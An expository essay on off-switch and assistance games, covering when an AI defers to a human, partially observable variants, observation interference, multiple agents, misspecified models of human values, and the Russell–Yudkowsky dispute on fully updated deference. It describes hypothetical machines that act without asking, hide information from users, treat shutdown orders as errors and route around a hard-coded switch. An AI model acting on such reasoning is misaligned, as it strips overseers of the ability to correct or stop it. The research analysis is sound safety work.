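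A commenter on the post doubts that small steps are safer, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the bits did. The commenter also thinks human irrationality does little harm if the machine has an exact model of it. The authors' side agrees that a wrong model of the human is a severe problem, but replies that nobody can reduce its error to zero.

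Asking about every small step also does poorly on their third test, the burden that questions place on the human. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and each takes up the human's time and attention. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. An optimal machine will therefore sometimes act on a guess without asking.

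The resulting rule is to ask when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a policy for agents that can ask users clarifying questions. At each turn, the agent computes the expected gain from every candidate question, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise, it acts on its current beliefs.

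*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a numerical example of the trade-off. A warehouse robot has detected that a fast grab from a damaged shelf would probably bring down the stack. For one type of operator, the grab has a payoff of −840, and asking first lowers the payoff by 100. If a question would lead such an operator to stop the grab, asking is worthwhile when the chance that she is this type exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent. Below that, the best policy for the robot and operator together is for the robot to go ahead without asking, even though it knows about the shelf.

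A machine can also learn such a trade-off. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, an AI learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low. Its incentive to ask comes from those rewards, without any built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

Freedman and Gleave think these failures may be fairly mild, because the machines in their examples typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out a proposal the human has refused. The 100-round machine fits this description, since it sits idle. Their point is less reassuring for the other two tests, where a machine may act before the human has had any chance to refuse if it calculates that the answer would be unreliable or that the penalty for asking is too high.

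### Whether the machine should obey anyway

One reply is that a machine serving a fallible person shouldn't always obey her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a human orders a robot to take a particular action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot shares her goals but has to infer her preferences from her orders. The optimal robot provably obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the human's own decisions. If she never errs, the robot can't improve on those decisions anyway, because her current order is the best action under every set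 of preferences that fits her past orders. If she does err, then after enough orders the robot knows her preferences well enough to recognize some of her mistakes, provided its prior gave her true preferences some probability.

In another simulation, a robot chose among ten actions for a human whose preferences depended on ten features. As the robot learned her preferences, it outperformed an obedient robot and obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When the human made more errors, disobedience eventually helped more, but the gain took longer to appear because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

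These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human, and Milli and colleagues consider it almost certain that real models will be wrong. They therefore recommend that, for now, robots "err on the side of obedience". One way is to make the robot obey unconditionally for an initial period, such as the first ten orders.

Another option is to change how the robot infers preferences. The optimal robot weighs the human's orders against its prior, whereas a *maximum-likelihood* robot uses no prior and adopts the preferences that make her orders most probable. If the human is noisily rational, the maximum-likelihood robot follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences in this setting would. Its actions also stay the same if its designers get β wrong, while the optimal robot's can change. But it too obeys less as it learns, so the protection is strongest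 at the start.

Neth accepts that an assistant may be acting rationally when it declines to defer. It assigns a high probability to the hotel being right for Harriet, so it treats a refusal as quite possibly misleading. An outsider would find this reasonable if the assistant's prior was reasonable, but alarming if the prior was strange. The off-switch game was attractive because the machine would defer whatever its prior was, which seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct objective. He borrows an example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

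The two hotels illustrate roughly how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the assistant believes that Harriet's utilities run from −10 to 90 and that 2 percent of her answers are misleading. If its prior is correct, forcing it to defer lowers her average utility by 0.32. But if the utilities really run from −40 to 60, booking without asking gives her an average of only 10, while deferring would give her 17.48. The assistant has already settled on its prior and can't account for this second possibility, so its designer would have to require it to defer. If these are the only two possibilities, the designer should do that unless she is more than about 96 percent sure that the prior is right.

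## When the human and the machine know different things

Even a human with sound judgment can answer wrongly if the machine knows something she doesn't. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, where Harriet knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes that assumption. In this version, the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and the payoff from the action depends on all of it. The machine still has its three moves, asking still doesn't reduce the payoff, and both players want the same payoff and reason perfectly. Garber and colleagues look for the *optimal policy pair*, the pair of rules, one for each player's behavior, that gives the highest average payoff.

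### The file-deletion game

Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

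| Harriet's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crashed computer, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose the machine always asks. Harriet can't tell which code she is approving, so she has to decide by the average value of approving. On version 1.0, that average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Over the four equally likely cases, the pair earns an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

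Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while Harriet answers as before. This pair of policies averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, more than any other pair. So the machine bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time in optimal play.

Harriet's answers are right for modern code but backwards for legacy code. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5, while running it is worth 1. The incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code. In the one-sided game, a human had to be irrational to favor the worse actions, but here lacking a fact is enough to make her do so.

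Harriet can also learn from being asked, because the machine never asks about legacy code and she can infer from any question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as a form of implicit communication, conveying up to one bit. It doesn't change her answers in this game, but it can in others.

### Who should decide

A player's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing about the situation to what the other player already observes. Under Garber and colleagues' Proposition 4.3, if the machine's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always defers. If Harriet's are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the machine never defers. The player who knows more can make any decision the two could have reached together, so leaving the decision to that player loses nothing. This holds even if neither player knows the whole situation.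 The original theorem is an instance of the first case, because Harriet knew everything the machine knew, plus her own preferences.

The second case is less reassuring. Very capable machines are the main reason people worry about off switches, and Garber and colleagues point out that such machines may have more sensors and faster computation than any human. A machine that knew everything relevant that Harriet knows would never need her approval. Sensors alone wouldn't give it all that knowledge, though. It would also have to know what she wants, because her observations in this game include her preferences.

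One might expect a machine to defer more as Harriet learns more, since the machine always can defer once she knows everything it does. A second file-deletion example shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| Harriet's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

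If Harriet can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, which look the same to her, and approves on 2.0. The machine's best policy is to ask about both types of code, and the pair earns 1.

If Harriet can see the full number, she does better to approve on 1.1 as well, because the 3 she gains with type B outweighs the 2 she loses with type A. But her answers about type A get worse, because she now refuses it on 1.0, where it would help, and approves it on 1.1, where it does harm. The machine therefore runs type A without asking, and the pair earns 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it had kept asking about everything. So Harriet gains from the extra digit either way, but she gains more if the machine stops consulting her about half of the code.

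Taking information away from the machine can also backfire by making it consult the human less often. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, a bug-fixing assistant can tell whether a codebase has few, some or many bugs, and it asks its user when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

### A little communication

One possible remedy is to let the machine tell Harriet what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can send her everything it has observed without penalty, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. But if it can send only part of what it has observed, it may defer less than if it could send nothing.

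Their example has three kinds of code, which only the machine can tell apart, and four kinds of computer, which only Harriet can. With all twelve combinations equally likely, and one payoff adjusted, it looks like this:

| Harriet's computer | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| Second kind | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| Third kind | −30 | −30 | 4 |
| Fourth kind | 30 | 30 | 30 |

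Without messages, the machine always asks, Harriet approves only on the fourth kind of computer, and the pair earns 7.5. If the machine can attach one of two labels to its question, the best use of the labels is to separate X from Y, because confusing those two loses 30. That leaves no label for Z, where a mistake loses at most 3, so the machine runs Z without asking and the pair earns about 9.83. If it asked about Z under the same label as Y, they would earn 9.75. With a third label, the machine can ask every time again, and the pair earns about 10.33.

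The payoff of 4 is 3 in the example as printed. With a 3, always asking ties with running Z without asking, so the printed numbers don't quite prove the claim. Changing the 3 to a 4 fixes this. Making code Z more common and scaling the payoffs to match can also make the machine's questions as rare as one likes.

### Benefit without deference

In all of these games, the machine that bypasses Harriet gives her a higher payoff than one that always asks. Forcing the machine in the first file-deletion game to ask every time would lower her average payoff by 3/4. Being beneficial and deferring are therefore different properties even in a model where nobody makes a mistake or has a conflicting interest. Aran Nayebi has since proved, in a different framework, that deference and net benefit are independent.

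When the same game allows free communication, the pair can earn 2 with complete deference or with none. The machine can always defer if it can tell Harriet which code it has, and it never needs to defer if she can instead tell it which version she has. A proof that a machine maximizes this payoff therefore does not establish whether anyone can stop it.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing Harriet can be a problem even when it raises her payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Their first example shows how this could hurt her. The two policies differ in only one of the four cases, legacy code on version 1.0, where the payoff is 3 if the machine bypasses her and 0 if it asks. Suppose that deleting those files actually gave Harriet a payoff of -3, perhaps because the old computer holds the only copies. If the machine always asks, she refuses on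 version 1.0 and the average payoff is still 1. If it bypasses her, the average is 1/4. The machine bypasses her only because it uses the incorrect payoff of 3, which she would have corrected if asked.

The examples prove that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are "natural", meaning that they turn up frequently in the real world. Optimal play may also be too hard to compute. Deciding whether some pair of policies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large game. But much of the trouble doesn't depend on sophisticated play. The version-number and bug-fixing examples both have the same outcome if Harriet infers nothing from the fact that the machine is asking.

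### Controlling what the human sees

If Harriet ignores what the machine's questions imply, knowing more can even make her worse off. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the pair earns 1/3 when she can tell three situations apart and 1/2 when two of them look the same to her. When she can't distinguish those two, she approves in both, and the machine uses its own knowledge to withhold the proposal when approval would do more harm than good. A machine that could control what she sees would therefore have a reason to keep her from telling the two situations apart.

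*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies this kind of incentive in general. It defines an action as *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative view. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goals might take such an action.

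The machine may hide information from the human in order to pass on something it knows. Suppose Harriet lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, so that she can install one. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the machine can see which. If it has no way to tell her, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Every optimal policy pair in this game involves such interference with what she sees. But if Harriet knows that the machine filters the list this way, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair without interference, if interference is judged by the machine's policy as a whole rather than by its separate actions.

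Emmons and colleagues also prove that the machine never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. In one example without private information, an optimal assistant switches error logging back on so that the human can see whether an installation failed. They doubt that unlimited messaging without penalty is realistic, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

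The machine may also interfere to find out what Harriet wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the machine will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics chips. Her choice would reveal nothing about which of those she prefers, so the machine disguises one of the two as a graphics computer and watches which she picks. Here the policy as a whole interferes, not just a single action. Harriet and the machine could avoid this by communicating freely in both directions. Harriet could also signal her preference through an agreed code, but she would then sometimes have to pick a computer she likes less, which Emmons and colleagues find implausible.

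The third reason is human error. Harriet must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the machine shows her the summary. The model assumes she makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so she is more likely to choose wrongly when the manual tells her the difference is only 1. With the summary, she always chooses as if the difference were 4, the average. An assistant with a wrong model of her mistakes could withhold the manual without helping her.

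Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game with five products, in which the human and the machine each see part of a product's value and the machine can hide products from her. When the machine had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the machine's private information increased. When her choices were close to random, the machine's best policy was to hide four of the five products and so make the choice for her, although it had private information about only two of them.

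Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A user who takes the disguised computer at face value has no such protection. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Several machines

A person may also have several machines working for her at once. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies whether machines that would each defer alone also defer as a group. It assumes that the machines' beliefs are normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human is noisily rational. Under these assumptions, a single machine defers if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

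Two machines that would each defer on their own will also defer together if the value of both acting is the sum of their separate values. This is true whatever the machines believe about those values. But if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum, they may not defer together.

Suppose one program books Harriet's flight and another books her hotel. Each expects its own booking to be worth 0.4 by itself. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold for booking without asking is 0.5, so each program would ask Harriet if it were alone. Now suppose that having both bookings is worth 0.15 more than the sum of the two. If the hotel program expects the flight program to book without asking, its own booking adds 0.55 on average, which is above the threshold, so it books without asking too. The same reasoning applies to the flight program. Both programs booking without asking Harriet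 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own move.

This failure depends on her making mistakes. If she always picked the best combination of bookings, asking would be at least as good as the alternatives for each program, whatever the other program did. This follows from the same case-by-case argument as in Theorem 1. Agrawal and colleagues also count it as a failure when a machine switches itself off without asking, which is usually less worrying than acting without asking.

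The machines may also serve different people. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each country has its own payoff, and the case lies outside their formal framework. If one system is off, the other gets 5 by asking its human and 4 by acting, so it asks. If both systems are on, each gets 6 when both ask and 3 when both act. But a system that asks while the other acts gets only 2, so if each expects the other to act, both will act. The humans are then worse off for being bypassed, unlike in the file-deletion game.

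*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model in which two machines each choose between two actions or hand the choice to a human who is rational only some of the time. When the machines share the same payoffs but are unsure what those are, both ask for supervision under some combinations of their beliefs and the human's reliability. When they are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases a machine asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational. A machine that often asks for supervision may therefore not be getting good answers.

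## When the machine's model of human values is wrong

A machine can be unsure what Harriet wants and still have a model of her that no evidence will correct. The model consists of a prior over the preferences she might have and a rule for how each preference would show in her behavior. If her real preferences are missing from the prior, or the rule is wrong, the model is misspecified. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the preferences in the prior, but a preference that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

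Suppose the flight program again starts out 60 percent sure that Harriet prefers windows to aisles, and assumes that she takes the kind of seat she prefers on 80 percent of her flights. In fact she cares about neither and takes whichever free seat is nearest the front. Over 20 flights, this happens to be a window 12 times and an aisle 8 times. Each window multiplies the odds that she prefers windows by four and each aisle divides them by four, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 384. The program is now 99.7 percent sure that she prefers windows, and it will book her a window seat in row 40 even when an aisle seat is free in row 2. It became confident of something false even though it started out uncertain and calculated correctly. The off-switch theorem offers little protection against this, because the machine computes Δ from the same wrong beliefs.

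### A plus for a minus

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a single programming error can do. Carey was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. In his game, a machine chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10 percent of cases, independently of θ, the programmers have typed a plus for the minus, and the machine maximizes the wrong formula:

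| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine computes it | 2 | 54 |

Harriet tells the machine which action to take, and the machine treats her order as evidence about θ. This works well if the machine's formula is correct. But the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she orders, because its formula ranks that action higher for both values of θ. In 5 percent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so Harriet loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in the other 95 percent, so the expected value is negative whatever she does. With the best possible orders it is −1.05.

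The game is still a losing one if Harriet has an off switch. After the machine has started on the risky action, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it carries on. It is uncertain about θ and its prior over θ is correct, but the formula it uses to turn θ into a reward is wrong. Under that formula, neither value of θ involves any harm, so L in the off-switch theorem is zero. The machine also assumes that Harriet gives a random order up to 1 percent of the time, so it treats her shutdown order as a mistake.

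The outcome changes if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. Harriet can then order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one anyway. A sound machine earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (She can do better still, with an average of 1.45, by ordering the risky action when θ is 0.)

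The negative total depends on the numbers, which Carey chose to make the point. If the sign error occurred in fewer than about 6 percent of cases, the game would be worth playing even without a working switch. But only the hard-coded switch prevents the loss of 50, whatever the error rate.

In Carey's next game, the machine can reach the risky payoff by a route that avoids the state in which the hard-coded switch works. The faulty machine takes this route to avoid a shutdown, because its model predicts that Harriet would order one only by mistake. Harriet loses 50 in the same 5 percent of cases, and the expected value is negative again.

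Two obvious repairs also fail. The first gives the machine a large reward for shutting down. It then stops avoiding the switch, but the sound machine shuts down as well and the game is worth nothing. The second gives the machine, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. If avoiding the switch carries even a slight disadvantage, Harriet can still switch the machine off and the game is worth 0.9 again. If avoiding it brings a slight gain, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else, the machine avoids it and the game has a negative value. If the machine is exactly indifferent between avoiding the switch and leaving it alone, its choice is undefined.

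A trial period would not catch every such error either. Milli and colleagues suggested having a robot obey for a while and then checking whether its model predicts the orders it received. Carey imagines a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human, Harriet, always orders the good one, so the machine predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but from then on it always does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the machine would ignore all her later orders to shut down.

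Carey concludes that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should not rely on an error-free prior and reward function. He would rather safety depended on one small, simple module whose code engineers could ideally verify rigorously. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the machine. The machine must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the machine's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, adds that a machine that learns its utility function still needs other safeguards.

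The module is the easier part of this proposal. Whether the machine leaves the module alone depends on the machine's incentives, which come from the possibly faulty reward function. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a suitable system within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't describe one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by starting from an arbitrary goal instead of assuming that the machine already serves a human's utility. It gives a method for converting any goal into one under which the machine accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes the button press.

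### How wrong the model of the human can be

Careful engineers might catch a sign error. The rule that connects preferences to behavior is a more persistent problem, because nobody has a correct one for people. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the general method of inferring a reward function from what an agent does, needs such a rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows how far a person can depart from the commonly used rules before the machine draws the wrong conclusions, even with unlimited data.

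A machine that assumes people always act optimally may misjudge what a person wants if she departs from optimal behavior even slightly. A machine that assumes people are noisily rational will still identify the best course of action for anyone who takes every available action with some probability and the best ones most often. But it may also need to rank the other options, for instance when the best is unavailable. It will get the whole ranking right only if the person is noisily rational in exactly the way the model assumes, though it can have the wrong value of β, her proneness to error. Whether the machine should ask her also depends on β, so with the wrong value it could rank all her preferences correctly and still wrongly decide not to consult her.

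Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. Suppose Harriet values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so she doesn't mind whether she borrows $900 now and repays $1,000 in a year. A machine that puts her discount factor at 0.91 calculates that the repayment costs her $910 in today's money. Because she is indifferent to the loan, it infers that something else about borrowing must be worth $10 to her. It might then pay a fee of up to $10 for a loan that it repays the same day. The imaginary benefit grows in proportion to the loan. A machine can misjudge her in a similar way if it is slightly wrong about how likely her actions are to have certain effects.

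*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for a very wide class of models, any error in the discount factor or in the model of the environment, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, and such an error can produce a distance of 0.5. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a discount factor close to the true one would give a reward function similar to the true one.

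They prove a similar result for small errors about behavior itself. Under every continuous model, including the noisily rational one, an arbitrarily small change in what the person does can make the inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible. Suppose Harriet has β = 10. She approves a hotel 50.25 percent of the time if it is worth 0.1 to her, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worth −0.1. A machine whose model is off by half a percentage point can therefore get the sign of her preference wrong.

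Harriet barely cares about the hotel, so the mistake in that example hardly matters to her. Skalse and Abate's scale compares rankings without measuring how much is at stake, so a large distance need not mean a large loss. The loan is more worrying because the error there grows with the stakes. These are all worst-case results. They show that the machine could infer the wrong values, but not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions the machine considers might remove the bad cases, but the true reward function would have to be among those that remain.

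Their 2024 paper also describes exactly which errors are harmless. The noisily rational model keeps the inferred reward close to the true one if, and only if, the person acts as a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result that fits this condition. It considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes. If some nearby reward function explains the demonstrator's behavior, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own reward does. The method is therefore safe against small errors of this form, but it cannot establish whether a real person's errors have that form.

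In practice, the choice of human model affects how well an assistant performs. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a block-building game on eight models of the human player and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on players modeled as rational or noisily rational did worst. Those trained on a family of models called piKL, which combines planning with imitation of real players, did best. These tests used simulated players, so they measure how well an assistant works with a model of a person rather than a real one.

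Researchers could also learn the rule from data instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses ways to do this using tasks in which the person's reward is already known. In a driving task, for example, everyone agrees that hitting obstacles is bad, so collisions are evidence about a driver's skill rather than her preferences. The machine can then apply what it has learned to tasks where the reward is unknown, if people behave the same way there. They may not, for instance if they are still finding out what they like, a case that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers. Without some known rewards, the data can't distinguish a person's preferences from her mistakes. If Harriet keeps booking noisy hotels, she may like noise or she may be bad at choosing hotels. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner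 that prefers the simplest overall explanation can't recover both a person's goals and her way of pursuing them from a single set of data.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and his colleagues there have a more general objection to deriving deference from uncertainty. A machine that defers because it has something to learn from people will stop deferring when it has learned all it expects to. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

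*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, explains it with office supplies. (CHAI is Russell's center at Berkeley.) A machine thinks that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. Suppose that making only the right product is worth 100 and that people working without the machine would achieve 60. Both figures are invented. The machine can then expect the following:

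| What the machine does next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off and carry on without it | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which product they want, and make that | 100, less the cost of finding out |

Without the option in the last row, the machine would let people switch it off, and it would have more reason to do so as the number of possibilities grew, because any single guess would be less likely to be right. But the last option is better than all the others unless finding out has large drawbacks. The one-round off-switch game leaves out this option. It also leaves out the old hotel reviews that would have made asking Harriet pointless.

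A machine can stop deferring to humans while it is still uncertain about their values. Yudkowsky replies to Russell that it stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty. From then on it can only average over that uncertainty, and it behaves like a machine with a fixed objective. It can also predict this point and resist being switched off long before it reaches it.

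A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn any more by watching people. But the machine lets people take over only because it believes they act on the values it is trying to serve, and if it believes that, it can learn those values from what they do. Making it believe that it can't would therefore remove its reason to let them take over.

The comparison in the table depends on what happens after a shutdown. People might repair and restart the machine, and if the repaired machine did as well as the original, shutdown could be worth nearly 100. But the machine judges the repair by its own model. If it expects the programmers to change the rule it uses to interpret them, it will expect the repaired machine to pursue the wrong thing.

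Defenders of assistance games reply that there is nothing wrong with this. Deference is only a means of getting Harriet what she wants, so a machine that has correctly learned what that is no longer needs her correction. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot obeyed less as it learned, and the human was better off. On this view, the paperclip story is alarming only because the machine has learned something absurd. Russell says that such a machine could exist only if its designers gave zero prior probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. With a broad prior, it would gradually converge on the truth, and in the meantime act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

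The designers of the flight program don't need to know what Harriet wants, as long as their prior doesn't rule it out. Suppose they had included the possibility that she wants to sit near the front and would therefore take the frontmost free seat 95 percent of the time. Even if they had given this a prior probability of only one in a million, its probability after the same 20 flights would be about 77 percent. With a prior of 1 percent, it would be above 99.99 percent.

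But they do need the right rule for how she acts on it. If Harriet never looked at the seat map, and the airline's website always preselected the frontmost free seat to make boarding easier, the program would become equally certain that she likes the front, and it would be wrong. Considering a wider range of seat preferences would not help, because the program wrongly assumes that the choices were hers. Carey's faulty machine has the same problem because it combines a correct prior over θ with the wrong formula for what θ means. To be safe from every such error, Carey argues, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

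Russell offers a fallback argument for when the prior rules out the true utility function. The prior may still include one that differs by only 0.1 percent, so that maximizing it gives people at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. That would probably still be far more than they could achieve unaided. This is correct, but it defines closeness by how much utility people end up with. Numerical closeness between the functions doesn't guarantee a similar result. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can have arbitrarily close values and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Yudkowsky expects that every rule anyone now knows how to write down would end up far from human values, and that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about.

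Russell also rejects the complaint that learning values merely moves the problem up a level. By analogy, he argues that writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he argues that the machine won't let anyone fix the rule if it is wrong.

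Another of Russell's replies draws on the off-switch game. If the machine proposes to do nothing and keep observing, and this is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks what the issue is. If it might do harm, the machine has a reason to ask first. That holds if the machine is right about what is harmless. A machine that doesn't count Harriet's loss of control as a harm would have no reason to ask.

The essay concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine's model of human utility could be wrong in a way that can't be corrected. If it could, the machine would stop deferring in exactly the cases where people most need it to defer; if not, it would stop only because it had learned its job. Fully updated deference is therefore less a separate flaw in the uncertainty approach than a reason why uncertainty can't make up for misspecification. Skalse and Abate's results support Yudkowsky to the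 extent that the models now in use provide no guarantee against such errors, but they don't show that the errors would be catastrophic. A machine could misjudge Harriet's discount factor and still learn that people don't want to be killed, since almost everything they say and do is evidence of that.

Real machines also may not be uncertain in the relevant sense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems normally have settled goals, though it offers no proof and acknowledges rival conjectures.

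### Whether there is a utility function to learn

Both sides have so far assumed that Harriet has a true utility function, which the machine may get wrong. The 2022 essay also questions this assumption. Its author frowned and cursed at the keyboard while rewriting the essay several times, and a machine that took this behavior at face value might infer a preference for working that way. People want different things at different times, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and may want something under one description but not under another. Somebody has to decide how the machine resolves such conflicts, and the essay notes that some resolutions would be very bad for the person concerned.

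Spizzirri (2026) makes a more principled version of the objection in *The Specification Trap*. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order. According to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct order. Spizzirri adds that behavior shows what people choose, not what they ought to choose, and that more data can't close this gap. Assistance games deal with this by assuming that a utility function exists, which Spizzirri considers a moral commitment disguised as a modeling choice.

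If Berlin is right, one premise of the off-switch theorem fails. Suppose Harriet is visiting her mother and can't weigh the money she would save at a distant hotel against the time with her mother she would lose. Then U has no definite sign, and the rational human in the theorem has no answer to give. If Harriet's answers vary as a result, a machine that assumes a single utility function will attribute the variation to a high β and have less reason to ask her.

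*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the assistance-game approach but drops the single utility function. It argues that the real limitation is the assumption that one precise utility model can describe human preferences. It proposes that the machine represent those preferences as incomplete, so that some pairs of options have no ranking, and that it remain uncertain and defer as before. In the hotel example, the machine could keep one utility function for money and another for Harriet's time with her mother. It would book the hotel if both functions favored it strongly enough, and otherwise ask Harriet. The paper also proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of success elsewhere could outweigh ignoring one. The designers have to build in that priority, as they did with Carey's hard-coded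 switch, because it doesn't follow from the machine's uncertainty.

Spizzirri accepts that keeping several objectives is an improvement, but thinks it only postpones the problem. When the machine acts, it must choose among the options that no other option beats on every objective. It can weight the objectives, which brings back the common measure. It can also choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which is impractical on a large scale. Asking is less of a problem in an assistance game, since the machine needs to ask only when the objectives disagree and the choice matters. But if Harriet herself has no answer, asking her gives the machine a decision without telling it what is good for her.

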